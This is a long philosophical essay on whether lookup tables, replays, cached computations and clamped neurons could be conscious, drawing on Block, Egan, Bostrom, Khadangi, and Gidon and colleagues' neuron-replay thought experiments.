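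In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described a machine that could take part in any typed conversation lasting an hour or less. English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed, so the number of possible conversations of that length is enormous but finite. A team of programmers records all those in which at least one party talks sense. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the person answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them. The programmers might make the replies convincing by always writing what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

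Block thinks the lookup-table machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compares the machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other, so that his brilliant moves are no evidence that he is brilliant.

By intelligence Block means thought or reason, so his verdict isn't directly about experience. But he extends the example to a whole robot. If its sense organs deliver only a finite number of different signals, like a camera that produces a grid of black and white dots, programmers could in principle list every possible history of stimulation and store a response to each. The robot would then act as a person would in every situation. If a replay lacked experience only because it couldn't respond to different inputs, this robot should have experience.

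*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, agrees that the conversation machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows this. Even if that is right, the comparison with replays requires only that the machine give suitable answers without deriving them, and it does.

A functionalist can still object that the table reproduces only behaviour. The machine's state is its place in a conversation, and nothing in it corresponds to the separate, interacting parts of a brain. In a mailing list post in April 2008, Lee Corbin described a table that partly meets this objection. It stores states instead of remarks, and uses the system's current state as the address of the next.

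For the ring of five cells, such a table has 32 rows. The row for 01010 gives 10001, and the row for 11010 gives 11000. If someone flips the first cell at step two, the ring goes to 11000, as it does when a computer applies the rule. The pattern in the cells determines which row is used, so each state helps bring about the next. Corbin nevertheless denied that such a table would be conscious. He had abandoned strict functionalism many years earlier, partly because he thought it would force him to dismiss ordinary moral concern about other people's suffering.

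It is hard to say exactly what the table leaves out. The ring's ordinary rule can also be written as a table, with four rows, one for each combination of a cell's two neighbours. A circuit that follows the rule gives a fixed response to each combination. Applying the rule to all five cells therefore takes five small lookups, while Corbin's table takes one large one.

A commenter on *an ethical puzzle about brain emulation* imagined a series of such tables. At one end, someone points a telescope at a gigantic table in space and reads off what a simulated brain would do under torture. Later tables each cover a smaller part, from a major brain region to a group of neurons, a single neuron, and finally a logic gate. The commenter thought that neuron-level lookups probably produce some experience every time, whereas a whole-brain table would involve experience only once, if at all, when somebody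 generated it.

The difference may lie in how the parts affect one another. With the small tables, the second cell's next value depends physically on cells one and three. With the large table, the entire pattern selects a row, and the row supplies all five values at once. The second cell's value still varies with its neighbours as it should, but only because someone filled in the rows that way. A functionalist who cares about this difference can accept tables for neurons and object to a table for the whole brain.

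### Where the table came from

In *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky calculates that a table of all conversations of twenty remarks, with ten words per remark and a vocabulary of only 850 words, would need 7.6 × 10<sup>585</sup> entries. He argues that a table so improbable needs an explanation. The obvious explanation is that someone took a complete specification of a brain and computed its response to every possible input, which would have meant simulating an immense number of people, many in extreme pain.

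Yudkowsky's *GAZP vs. GLUT* argues that a body controlled by a lookup table talks about consciousness because a conscious process produced the entries. It compares this to a mobile phone, which can also talk about consciousness because there is a person at the other end. If a philosopher says that a random device generated the table, Yudkowsky asks what picked the one humanlike table from all the others, since whatever did so was probably conscious. If someone drew the right table by luck, he thinks the table would not be conscious.

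The phone comparison explains where the words come from, but it is misleading about when the experience occurs. A person on the phone is thinking during the call, whereas the people whose responses fill the table finished thinking before anyone consulted it, as Block's programmers did. Block contrasts his machine with a two-way radio for this reason. If computing is what matters, consulting an entry later no more produces an experience than replaying a recording does, since the table is itself a recording, with a branch for everything that might have happened.

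The computing done beforehand also doesn't have to simulate the person who seems to be speaking. Block's programmers imagine what Aunt Bertha would say and may never simulate her, so the experiences behind her lines are the programmers' own.

One of Yudkowsky's commenters had no difficulty with the idea of a conscious lookup table, and the title of an essay by Julian (2026), *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, states a similar position.

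### Counting to ten out of order

In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), a simulated man counts to ten while an experimenter changes how the computer runs him. The computer leaves longer and longer gaps between the simulation's states, and later runs them out of order. The man notices nothing. In any state where he says "seven", he remembers having just said "six", whatever the computer was doing a moment before.

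His failure to notice is weak evidence that he is conscious during the scrambled run, because a replay of the same states would contain the same memories and the same report that everything felt normal. How the computer could run a later state first is a more useful question, since something has to determine what that state is.

A computer can work out the ring's states out of order without any preparation. The two-step shortcut has a three-step counterpart, in which a cell will be 1 three steps from now if an odd number of the other four cells are 1 now. Starting from 00100, a computer can therefore work out the fourth state, 11011, before the third, 10001, or the second, 01010. It derives all three directly from the first state, so it doesn't need the second state to get the third, or the third to get the fourth.

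This works for the ring because its rule is unusually simple. There is no reason to expect a similar formula for a brain. Without one, the computer would first have to compute the states in order, or do equivalent work, and save the results. It could then produce the scrambled run in two ways.

It could load the saved frames in a different order, as a shuffled replay. Or it could load the state before each frame and apply the rule to it. For the ring, it would load 10001 and compute 11011, then load 01010 and compute 10001, then load 00100 and compute 01010. Every transition would take place, but none would use the result of the one before it, because each starting state would come from the disk. This resembles the separated cells fed with recorded values, except that here the steps, rather than the cells, no longer affect one another.

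In both cases the man had already counted to ten during the original run. Whether he counts again depends partly on the size of the pieces. If the computer shuffles whole seconds and computes each second from a loaded starting state, each piece still contains a great deal of ordinary computing. If it shuffles single steps, no piece contains more than one transition, which is very little to support even a brief experience. Someone could therefore accept Egan's result for long pieces and reject it for short ones.

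### From a running mind to scattered disks

Egan's novel inspired the LessWrong post *Some thought experiments on digital consciousness*, which moves from computing to mere storage in four stages.

| Arrangement | What changes | The author's reaction |
|---|---|---|
| A computer works out each state of a mind and its surroundings | | A functionalist should call the mind conscious |
| The computer loads the saved states one at a time | The rule no longer produces the states | Tentatively still conscious |
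| The saved states stay on the disk | The states no longer occur one after another | Intuition fails, for reasons the author can't pin down |
| Every state is on a separate disk, perhaps in another galaxy | The states are no longer close together | Hard to believe that there is a mind |

The author tentatively accepts the replay as conscious because the computer's memory goes through the same states in the same order. But the disk holds bits just as memory does, so it is hard to see what is special about memory. If the bits on the disk are enough, an apparently lifeless hard drive could contain a living person whose time runs along a direction in space. The author also can't see why moving the frames farther apart should matter, since they were already separate, yet it seems absurd that data in different galaxies could form one mind.

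The last change is the most startling, but it probably makes the least difference. Frames that lie untouched on one disk already have no effect on one another, so moving them apart breaks no causal connection. The larger changes come earlier. A functionalist who requires each state to produce the next can reject playback. Someone who accepts playback because the states still progress can object to the static disk, where nothing progresses. The author hesitates because the test at each step is whether the same information is still there, and it always is.

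The author also considers recording the computer's transistors along with the grid, to capture the circuits that apply the rule. Loading that recording into a larger computer raises the original question again. The recording is more detailed, but its frames still don't produce one another.

A comment on another LessWrong post, *The conscious tape*, suggests a further difficulty for anyone who thinks stored information is enough. Any later state of a closed, deterministic machine can be described by its initial state and the number of steps, so the commenter asks whether one could run the machine simply by increasing a counter. For the ring, that would mean keeping 00100 and the rule, throwing away the other frames and counting upwards. All the information would still be there. If this isn't enough for experience, neither is the information in a full recording. If it is enough, the experience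 seems to depend on what someone could work out from the numbers, much as the rock's supposed computation depends on the observer's labels.

*The conscious tape* presents a dilemma. If consciousness is the output of a computation, a tape that stores the output is conscious. If consciousness is the process of computing, the method matters, but the post claims that no computational analysis would attribute an effect to one method and not to another with the same output. That claim is doubtful, because programmers distinguish between sorting algorithms that reach the same result by different steps, and a functionalist can identify experience with the steps without treating it as a mysterious extra output. One commenter was willing to call a tape of the machine's full history conscious. Another replied that a full trace of a program is not the program, but thought that a machine replaying the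 tape would reproduce the consciousness.

### A run with some steps cached

A computer could also compute some steps and read the others from storage. Suppose a machine running the ring tosses a coin before each step. If the coin lands heads, the machine applies the rule; if tails, it loads the state saved for that step during an earlier run. In the example below, the tosses are heads, tails and heads.

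| Step | Source of the state | Undisturbed | First cell flipped at step 2 | First cell flipped at step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | starting state | 00100 | 00100 | 00100 |
| 2 | rule | 01010 | 11010 | 01010 |
| 3 | cache | 10001 | 10001 | 00001 |
| 4 | rule | 11011 | 11011 | 10010 |

Without interference, the cells show the same patterns however the coin lands. Flipping a cell at step two has no effect on step three, because the cached copy replaces the whole pattern. Flipping a cell at step three does change step four, which is computed from step three. A change therefore carries over to the next step only if that step is computed.

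Programs usually cache differently, storing each result with the input that produced it and reading it back when that input recurs. The ring's fifth state, 01010, is the same as its second, so a computer that had saved its results could look up what followed 01010 last time and find 10001. It would never need the rule from the sixth state on, because the ring repeats the same three patterns indefinitely.

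This second machine keeps much of the influence between states that the coin-tossing machine loses, because it uses its present state to find the next one. If someone changes 01010 to 11010, the machine finds no saved result and applies the rule. It gradually builds Corbin's table, but only for the states it visits. How the machine selects a cached entry therefore matters more than whether it uses a cache. The previous state influences the next if the machine looks up the entry by that state, but not if it looks it up by step number.

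The coin-tossing machine is the harder case if the states are those of a brain. Someone who thinks computing is essential might say that experience occurs only at the computed steps. Experience would then switch on and off with the coin tosses, but the person would never notice, because every state contains memories of an uninterrupted life. Attributing experience to a single step is also odd, because at the LessWrong post's 10,000 steps per second, one step is presumably too short for a thought or a pain.

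The verdict is more plausible if experience requires an unbroken series of computed steps, but that requirement has awkward consequences. Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest experience takes a tenth of a second, or a thousand steps. If the computer reads one step in a thousand from the cache, at random, a given stretch of that length has about a 37 percent chance of containing no cached step. If it reads half the steps at random, the chance is one in 2<sup>1000</sup>, so a machine that does half the computing would have practically no experience. Even an occasional interruption of experience is hard to believe, since the cached state is exactly the one the rule would have given, and the computer continues from it normally.

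Another view is that the experience continues throughout. One argument for it is that no observer outside the machine could tell which steps came from storage, but anyone who opened the machine could, and experience need not be visible from outside anyway. More helpfully, *Which Computations Do I Care About?* suggests that it shouldn't matter whether a brain's memories are in neural connections, on a disk or on tape, as long as the brain gets the same content when it accesses them. People don't stop being conscious when they recall a name. But a brain that recalls a name uses its present state to retrieve something, whereas the coin-tossing machine replaces the entire state regardless of what the brain was doing.

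A long run of tails is also a problem for the second verdict. If the coin never lands heads, the machine only replays a recording. Anyone who says the experience continues throughout must either accept that a replay is conscious or say how much computing is needed. The remaining option is that the experience fades gradually.

### How much experience there is

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that there can be a fraction of an experience. He starts with two brains in exactly the same conscious state and asks whether there are two experiences or one. He calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification. The only defender of Unification he found in the literature was Zuboff, who wrote the story of the scattered brain.

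One of Bostrom's arguments for Duplication is moral. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain. And if the universe is infinite, every possible brain state probably occurs somewhere already, so nobody could cause additional suffering. His other main argument is about evidence. In an infinite universe, some observers will measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation wrongly. Most will measure it correctly, but experiences of a correct reading are more common only if identical experiences count separately.

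Bostrom then asks when one experience becomes two. A computer made of copper wires runs a simulated mind in a virtual world. An engineer puts a sheet of insulation lengthwise through every wire, splits the memory registers and logic gates in the same way, and moves the two halves apart. Moving the halves apart can hardly matter once they are insulated, so the second experience must begin when the insulation goes in. But no current was crossing the middle, so the insulation removes only the possibility that current would flow around a blockage from one half to the other. Bostrom infers that something like counterfactual dependence helps to determine how many minds there are. This gives Chalmers unexpected support, although a critic who doubts that unused possibilities matter could use the same argument to question the count.

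The engineer could also insulate one component at a time, creating short stretches of duplicate circuitry. Bostrom says that a duplicate stretch produces an additional experience once it is extensive enough to have produced one by itself. A single logic gate is too simple to do this. Alternatively, the engineer could run a very thin insulator through the whole computer and slowly thicken it. Bostrom models this with devices that let signals through with probability P. At P = 1 there is in effect one computer, and at P = 0 there are two. He concludes that with unreliable components or certain degrees of parallelism, the number of identical experiences may not be a whole number.

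His fraction is an amount of experience and doesn't make the experience vague or dim, so half of a vivid pain would still be vivid. This matters for Chalmers's argument about fading qualia and Bishop's deletions of unused code, because if the quantity of experience fell while its quality stayed the same, nobody would be seeing dim red while insisting that it was bright.

Bostrom doesn't discuss cached steps, but his approach to unreliable gates could be extended to the coin-tossing machine. There is one experience if the coin always lands heads and none if it always lands tails, so a biased coin might produce an intermediate amount. This avoids the flicker and any sharp cutoff, but the analogy is limited because an unreliable gate that happens to work still responds to its input, whereas a cached state replaces the response. There is also no reason to assume that computing half the steps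 gives half the experience, because the connections between successive steps matter too.

A more cautious view is that some mixtures of computed and cached steps have no definite answer. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *Counting Subjects*, allow for cases that are indeterminate or intermediate between no conscious subject and one. Indeterminacy seems the better description of a machine with many cached steps. Whether it has experience may have no yes or no answer, and accepting this doesn't require assigning it a fraction of a subject. An occasional cached step looks more like a brief interruption. If the machine uses its present state to look up the result, there may be no interruption, provided the lookup preserves the causal relations that matter.

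We can also adapt Bostrom's test for partial duplicates to runs in which the computer works out some parts of the brain at every step and loads the rest. The test is then whether the computed part, with the stored signals as its input, would be extensive enough to produce experience by itself. A person in a replayed world passes easily, because the computer works out the whole brain and loads only the surroundings.

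### Recorded torture

*An ethical puzzle about brain emulation* turns the question into one about harm. It starts with a man who is kidnapped, scanned, tortured and then restored, mentally and physically, to the way he was before. In the second scenario, a computer repeatedly simulates his brain during ten seconds of torture. In the third, it loads the saved steps of that simulation into memory. In the fourth, each step is encrypted with a secure cipher whose short key has been lost. The fifth uses a one-time pad, a random key as long as the data.

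The author is confident that the original torture is wrong and that the last scenario, which amounts to writing random digits to memory, is harmless. But it isn't clear where the wrong stops. The author also thinks the scenarios are fairly close to being practical. At one byte for each of 120 trillion synapses and a thousand steps per second, recording one second of torture would take 120 petabytes, which is a lot but not unimaginable.

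If experience requires computing, then loading a simulation's saved steps, unlike running it, cannot produce experience. A replay therefore adds no suffering, however often someone plays it and whether or not the frames are encrypted. The author describes the replay as a mere change of implementation, but it changes what causes each state, which on this view is the morally important change.

Encryption is a problem for anyone who thinks the right states are enough, because they must say whether a scrambled state still counts. We can encrypt the ring's frames by choosing a five-digit binary key and flipping each digit of a frame where the key has a 1. The key 11001 turns 01010 into 10011. If we use the same key for all four frames, someone who lost it could still recover the run by trying all 32 possible keys, because only the correct one gives back a sequence that follows the ring's rule.

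With a one-time pad, the key for the four frames has twenty binary digits. The 1,048,576 possible keys turn the scrambled frames into every possible list of four patterns. Thirty-two of these lists follow the rule, one for each possible starting pattern, and nothing in the scrambled frames favors one over another. Scrambled frames of a brain would fit a happy life as well as a painful one. Commenters on the puzzle pointed out that lengthening the key leads gradually from the short-key case to the one-time pad. One of them argued that the mind's information is partly in the key, so losing a short key doesn't destroy the mind, because a search would find it. This is a good account of where the information is, but it matters morally only if stored information can suffer.

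Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A simulation run this way still produces each state from the last, unlike a replay of saved frames, so a change to one state would affect those that follow. A commenter who thought that loading the saved frames was harmless was unsure about running the torture simulation under this kind of encryption, which seems the right reaction. A functionalist has to ask whether the brain's causal pattern survives in the encrypted process, and that is harder to settle than whether anyone could read the result.

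The total amount of suffering also depends on how we count repetitions. Under Bostrom's Duplication view, simulating the torture twice produces two experiences of it, while under Unification an exact repeat adds nothing. The commenter who imagined the series of lookup tables took a middle position, with repeated computing closer to Duplication and repeated lookups closer to Unification. The commenter also imagined an AI that uploads people's minds and saves so many results that it eventually looks up nearly everything they do. The AI might give far more people good lives with the same resources, but the commenter wasn't sure those lives would be worth as much.

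Someone who is unsure whether replays produce conscious experience has an easy reason not to play recorded torture for no purpose. It's harder to know how far to take this caution. If static frames could also produce suffering, keeping the recording might be as bad as playing it, and backing it up might create another victim.

### Loading a state and continuing from it

When a computer restores a saved simulation and lets it run, it derives the later states from the saved one, so this is not a replay. If the computer loads 10001 into the ring and applies the rule, it gets 11011. If someone flips the first cell between those two steps, the computer gets 10010.

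Khadangi (2026), in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, ran a test of this kind on four small language models. In each of twelve trials, a process ran a model up to a certain point, saved its intermediate results and an extra set of adjustable values that Khadangi had added to a file, and then ended. A new process loaded the file and continued the run. Its outputs and internal activity matched the reference run exactly in every trial.

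This is good evidence that the saved files contained what the models needed to continue in the same way. It isn't evidence about replays, because no trial loaded a series of recorded states without computing them. A faithful replay would also have matched the reference run exactly. Distinguishing computation from replay requires changing a state and checking whether later states change with it. Khadangi made a similar intervention in another experiment, where forcing a model to continue with one or the other of its two most likely next words, or parts of words, produced differences in its internal activity that were still measurable eight steps later.

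Khadangi proposes that a conscious subject must be a continuing physical process that inherits the consequences of its own earlier choices. On this view, a restart is a break because one process ends and another continues from its saved record, even if the two compute exactly the same thing. The trials don't establish that there is a break, which follows only from the proposal, and Khadangi says they provide no evidence about whether any of the models is conscious.

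A computational functionalist would usually regard the restart as a pause. If the coin-tossing machine loaded one cached state and then computed for an hour, they would have little reason to treat that hour differently from any other computed run. On Khadangi's proposal, the cached state could mark the end of one subject and perhaps the beginning of another. Both sides can agree that the computer is computing again, but they disagree about whether the same subject continues.

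## Replaying recorded activity into neurons, 2022 to 2026

Replaying activity in a living brain is harder than replaying a simulation from a disk, because neurons keep influencing one another unless something stops them. In 2022, Gidon and colleagues in Berlin and Tartu described how experimenters might do it by extending tools physiologists already use. They asked at what point the person whose brain was replaying would stop having the recorded experience. In 2025, they simulated a small replay on a computer and used it to argue against computational functionalism.

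### The green light and the button

The 2022 thought experiment sets Zuboff's scattered-brain scenario in a modern laboratory. A participant presses a button when she sees a green light, while experimenters record every action potential (the brief electrical impulse a neuron uses to signal) in her brain. Gidon and colleagues start from the hypothesis that these impulses cause her experience. If they do, reproducing them should reproduce the experience.

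The experimenters reproduce the recorded activity with a voltage clamp on every neuron. An amplifier measures the neuron's voltage through an electrode, compares it with a "command" voltage and injects the current needed to make the two match. If the recording supplies the command, every neuron fires exactly when it fired before. These include the neurons that control the participant's hand, so she presses the button again.

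If she doesn't see green this time, the hypothesis is false, because the same neurons fired at the same moments without the experience. Something else must matter, most obviously the neurons' influence on one another, which Gidon and colleagues think the replay removes. Anyone who says she does see green accepts that what causes a neuron to fire makes no difference.

That person then has to consider a replay with blocked synapses. The experimenters have given the participant's neurons receptors that stop working under light, so shining light on her brain disconnects all its neurons from one another, and switching the light off reconnects them. The clamps keep every neuron firing on schedule. The light doesn't reach the connections to her spinal cord, so she still presses the button. If she saw green in the plain replay but not in this one, then events at the synapses matter to experience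 even when they have no effect on which neurons fire. Saying that she still sees green means accepting that an experience can be spread over neurons that can't signal to one another.

Finally, surgeons cut her visual cortex free and take it out of her head, keeping it alive while the clamps drive both the cortex and the rest of her brain. Surgeons already remove temporal cortex that they consider healthy to reach the source of some epileptic seizures, and researchers can keep many of its neurons alive for a couple of days. Someone who thinks the experience survived the blocked synapses but not the cutting has to explain why only the second disconnection matters. If the experience survives the cutting but not the removal, then distance matters, and the size of a brain might affect its consciousness too. If it also survives the removal, the surgeons can keep cutting until the neurons are scattered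 across the world.

The neuroscientist Anna Schapiro polled people on Twitter about a similar case, in which the recorded experience was 30 seconds of waving at oneself in a mirror. A 2022 blog post, *How much can we change the causality of the brain*, reports the results. Seventy percent thought they would see themselves waving during a plain replay, 28 percent thought so with the synapses blocked, 24 percent with the neurons in laboratories around the world, and 11 percent if the laboratories mixed up their time zones and the neurons fired in the wrong order. The blogger also thinks the experience would be lost once the synapses were blocked, because the brain could no longer use its memories of earlier events or form a memory of this one.

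Gidon and colleagues then asked which theories of consciousness could imply that experience ends before the neurons are scattered, and found that many can't without an extra assumption. Francis Crick and Christof Koch tied consciousness to the firing of particular neurons, and those neurons fire throughout. Victor Lamme ties it to feedback between cortical areas, but if feedback matters only because it makes certain neurons fire, a clamp can make them fire instead. On theories that identify consciousness with the brain's electromagnetic field, experience could continue until the visual cortex is removed from the head, which changes the field. Gidon and colleagues' own theory concerns how certain cortical neurons combine signals that arrive at different branches. They admit that it doesn't settle the question, because it doesn't specify whether the influence of one branch matters in itself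 or only through the firing it causes.

Gidon and colleagues were less careful with functionalist theories. According to global workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it to many of its parts. They thought that a replay could reproduce the pattern of broadcasting, so the theory didn't rule out experience in the clamped brain. But broadcasting ordinarily means that other parts receive the message and use it, and in a replay that overrides every neuron, no part receives anything from the others. By 2025 they had reversed their position and argued that a functionalist must expect a replay to change or abolish experience.

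They defend the possibility of experience during a replay by comparing the brain to a heart. If someone recorded the activity of every muscle cell in a heart and played it back, the heart would pump blood even though its cells no longer triggered one another, and they ask why a brain should be different. A functionalist can answer that pumping is the heart's output, so it corresponds to pressing the button, which the replayed brain also does. But the driven heart no longer sets its own rhythm. If experience is more like an organ's internal regulation than its output, we should expect a replay to lose it.

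### What laboratories can do

Rodolfo Llinás and co-workers carried out part of this procedure in work published in 1974 and 1982. They recorded an impulse at the sending side of a squid's giant synapse, then clamped the same terminal to the recording. Gidon and colleagues quote the result that the receiving neuron's response was "virtually indistinguishable" from its response to the original impulse.

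The squid experiment, however, clamped only the sending side, leaving the receiving neuron free to respond so that the experimenters could measure its response. In the whole-brain replay, clamps hold both sides, so the receiving neuron would fire on schedule whatever input arrived. The squid result shows that a replayed impulse has its normal effects on an unclamped neuron, but not what happens when every neuron is clamped.

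Recording a whole human brain is a long way off. The largest electrode array that Gidon and colleagues could cite in 2022 had 65,536 channels, about one for every 1.3 million of the brain's 86 billion neurons.

Researchers now usually activate chosen neurons in living mice with light. They make the neurons produce a light-sensitive protein and shape a laser beam into a hologram, a pattern of spots that each fall on one cell. *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope* reports an experiment in awake mice that stimulated selected cells one after another, with ten 10-millisecond pulses each, while recording from thousands. Of the targeted cells, 70 percent responded. A spot can activate a neuron without landing exactly on it. *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations* gives measurements from 192 neurons in three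 mice, where the effect fell to half its maximum when the spot was 8.2 micrometres to the side of the cell or 16.2 above or below it.

The groups can also be very small. *Rapid rebalancing of co-tuned ensemble activity in the auditory cortex* reports tests on single cells and on groups of five. The speed of the devices that shape the beam also limits replay. According to the review *Technical development of two-photon optogenetic stimulation*, they typically need tens of milliseconds to change the pattern, although the fastest approach one millisecond. An impulse lasts about a millisecond, so only the fastest devices could keep up with a recording of every impulse.

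In these experiments, the light adds impulses to some neurons and leaves the others free to respond, so better equipment wouldn't turn them into tests of the thought experiment. In the visual cortex experiment, the researchers stimulated groups of neurons that prefer the same orientation, with no image on the screen, to see how the neurons they had not targeted would respond. The stimulation is an artificial input to a brain that still computes its own next state, much like the stored film shown to a viewer whose brain computes as usual. The same is true of the implants that let some blind people see shapes and even colours by stimulating their visual cortex.

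Gidon and colleagues suggest that implants could still provide a clue. If experience requires neurons to affect one another, then beyond a certain size, stimulating a larger area should make vision worse, because the electrodes would stop the neurons in that area from interacting. But a patient's report comes from the rest of the brain. If a perfect replay of the visual cortex sent those other areas exactly the signals they normally receive, the patient would describe the same scene whether or not the replayed area contributed any experience. A worse description would show that the signals leaving the area had changed, which could happen simply because the stimulation was crude.

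A whole-brain replay is even less informative, because the participant presses the button whether or not she experiences the green light. Asking her afterwards wouldn't help either. With her synapses working, she might remember seeing the light a second time, but the same physical changes would leave the same memory even if she had experienced nothing. One of the blog's commenters compares this to implanting a false memory. Gidon and colleagues call the replay a "plausible and decisive strategy" for finding out whether consciousness is based on activity or on cause and effect. It would be decisive only if the experimenters could learn the answer without relying on neurons they were controlling.

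They recognise that this leaves a moral problem. Replaying a recording of agony in an animal's brain might be as bad as causing the agony or as harmless as an experiment under perfect anaesthesia, and the animal's cries would be the same in either case.

An experiment now under way bears more directly on the dispute about unused alternatives, although it doesn't replay recorded activity. *Testing the role of spontaneous activity in visuospatial perception with patterned optogenetics* (Takahashi, Pontes Quero and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to switch off already silent neurons in a mouse's visual cortex. The mouse sees two striped patches, one on each side, and licks left or right depending on where the midpoint between them lies. For the first 200 milliseconds, light keeps inactive the parts of the primary visual cortex that don't respond to the patches. Integrated information theory,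 which ties experience to causal structure, predicts that the mouse will lose its sense of space on one side. The rival theories in the collaboration hold that neurons contribute only when they are active, so switching off truly silent ones should have no effect.

The main practical difficulty is finding neurons that are silent enough. In pilot recordings from two mice, Takahashi and colleagues found that firing in the visual cortex did not differ significantly from zero when the mice faced a grey screen. A black screen produced some activity, but not enough to affect another area the researchers monitored. A pattern of random grey squares produced enough activity to affect that area.

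This is close to Maudlin's case of the severed synapse, which played no part in a brain's activity before someone cut it. It has the same limit as the replay. Licking depends on neurons that fire, so if switching off the silent cells left all the others firing as before, the mouse would lick as before, whatever had happened to its experience. If the licking changed, firing must have changed somewhere, and anyone who thinks only activity matters could use that change to explain the result.

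### Five simulated neurons

In the 2025 paper, Gidon and colleagues replaced the participant with a simulated subject simple enough for anyone to inspect. Its visual cortex has five identical neurons, *a* to *e*. Two input nodes represent the relay between the eyes and the cortex, one driving *a* and the other driving *b*. Each cortical neuron receives signals from the three before it in a ring, so *d* receives them from *a*, *b* and *c*.

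The neurons follow equations based on the standard account of how sodium and potassium currents produce an impulse. Each cortical synapse drops to half its strength after an impulse and recovers over about a second, so that the neurons don't excite one another indefinitely.

A green light turns on both input nodes, which makes *a* and *b* fire. Together they excite the other three, so all five neurons fire. A red light turns on only the node that drives *b*, and a blue light only the node that drives *a*. One active neuron is not enough to make the others fire, so the full network responds only to green. Gidon and colleagues call this process hue-computation. The network stands in for whatever computation a functionalist thinks produces an experience, and they don't claim that five simulated neurons see colours. Readers may substitute a larger network.

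They recorded the voltage of each cortical neuron during the response to green and considered two ways of playing it back. A feedforward replay writes the recorded voltage into each neuron, regardless of the signals the neuron receives. This is like loading frames into the ring of five cells from the first section.

A feedback replay uses the voltage clamp the way it is used in a laboratory. It injects current only when a neuron's voltage departs from the recording, and it corrects the departure almost instantly. With no light on the screen and the green recording playing, the clamp injected *b* with the same current that *b* had received from its input node during the recording. The clamp replaced only this missing input, because the other cortical neurons were still sending *b* their usual signals.

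When the light was red, *b* received its normal input and no current from the clamp, while the clamp supplied the current that *a* was missing. All five neurons fired as though the light were green. When the light was green, the clamp injected no current into either neuron.

| Light and replay | What drives *a* and *b* from outside the cortex | What makes *c*, *d* and *e* fire | Would a different light have changed the firing? |
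|---|---|---|---|
| Green, amplifier off | Input nodes | Other neurons | Yes |
| Green, feedback replay | Input nodes | Other neurons | No |
| Red, feedback replay | Clamp for *a*, input node for *b* | Other neurons | No |
| None, feedback replay | Clamp | Other neurons | No |
| None, feedforward replay | Recording | Recording | No |

Only the feedforward replay loads every state without deriving any from another. In the feedback replay without a light, stored signals enter at the edge of the network, and the neurons generate the remaining activity themselves.

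This result undermines the assumption by Gidon and colleagues, at the start of their 2022 thought experiment, that clamping every neuron removes the effect of neurons on one another. If the synapses still work and every neuron fires as it did in the recording, every neuron also receives almost the same signals as before. A real voltage clamp would then change little, except where signals from the eyes were missing or noise had altered a neuron's activity. Most of the participant's neurons would still make one another fire.

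The clamps would not have to supply all of this current until the light had blocked the synapses. So with ordinary voltage clamps, the large causal change comes at the second stage, which is also where the share of people in Schapiro's poll who expected an experience fell from 70 to 28 percent. In a feedforward replay, the change would come at the first stage, but this would require a device that both controlled each neuron's voltage and cut the neuron off from its inputs.

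### Two ways of doing nothing

When the light is green, the neurons behave identically whether the clamp is on or off. Gidon and colleagues distinguish two types of nothing. In "Nothing type I", the clamp is switched off. In "Nothing type II", the clamp is on and monitoring every neuron, but it injects no current because there is nothing to correct.

Turning on the amplifier changes only what would have happened under a different stimulus. A red light would have made only *b* fire with the amplifier off, but all five neurons fire with it on. Gidon and colleagues call the feedback replay a counterfactual eraser because it removes every alternative course of activity without changing the actual one.

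Their argument against functionalism supposes that the subject is conscious of green because its brain computes hue. A computation consists partly in the different sequences of states that different inputs would produce. The armed clamp eliminates all but one of these sequences, which degrades or destroys the computation. If experience depends on the computation, the armed clamp must also change or abolish the experience, but they question how it could when it does nothing to the brain. They conclude that the possibility of changing a brain's computational structure without changing its activity counts against the idea that consciousness arises from computation, whether in a machine or in a brain.

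They suggest that "natural counterfactuals" may matter instead, meaning how a brain's material would respond to changes in things like temperature, acidity or pressure. Two systems can carry out the same computation but respond quite differently to such changes. They also warn that people are more likely to attribute consciousness to machines that lack it than to overlook it in machines that have it. The eraser gives little support to this warning because, by their own account, it works equally well on cultured neurons and computers. Aru, one of the three, also co-wrote *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, which treats the problem of counterfactuals as an objection to functionalism that leaves digital consciousness possible.

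Gidon and colleagues accept that glasses that turn everything green don't affect the computation behind the experience of green, even though someone wearing them will never respond to red. They say the same about replaying recorded activity into the two input nodes. This puts them in an awkward position, because a feedback replay without a light gives *a* and *b* the same currents that those nodes would have given them, and differs only in what the clamps would do if something went wrong.

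Gidon and colleagues compare the eraser with a device that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined in 1969. In Frankfurt's example, Jones plans to do something immoral. Someone has secretly put the device in his brain to make him go through with the plan if he changes his mind. He doesn't change his mind, so the device never acts. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is responsible for what he did even though he could not have done otherwise.

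Frankfurt's device only has to secure an outcome, perhaps by nudging a few neurons, whereas a counterfactual eraser prescribes what every neuron does at every moment. If someone put an eraser in Jones's brain and he acted exactly as it prescribed, Frankfurt would still hold him responsible. A functionalist who thinks that alternatives are necessary for consciousness might have to add that Jones was barely conscious, or not conscious at all, when he acted. Gidon and colleagues present this as another problem for functionalism. It could also support a different kind of functionalism, since Frankfurt concluded that responsibility depends on what actually produced the act.

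### Whether an armed clamp belongs to the system

The argument depends on the clamp changing what the brain computes. Gidon and colleagues acknowledge that this is not obvious, because the clamp seems to be a separate instrument that never interferes. They answer by describing the case as a Turing machine. A feedforward replay bypasses the machine's rules and gives its read/write head a fixed list of instructions. A feedback replay lets the rules guide the head but overwrites any step that departs from the list. In both cases the machine can no longer reach most of the states its rules allow, so Gidon and colleagues count the clamp as part of the transition function. They say that presenting a red light is enough to show that the organisation has changed.

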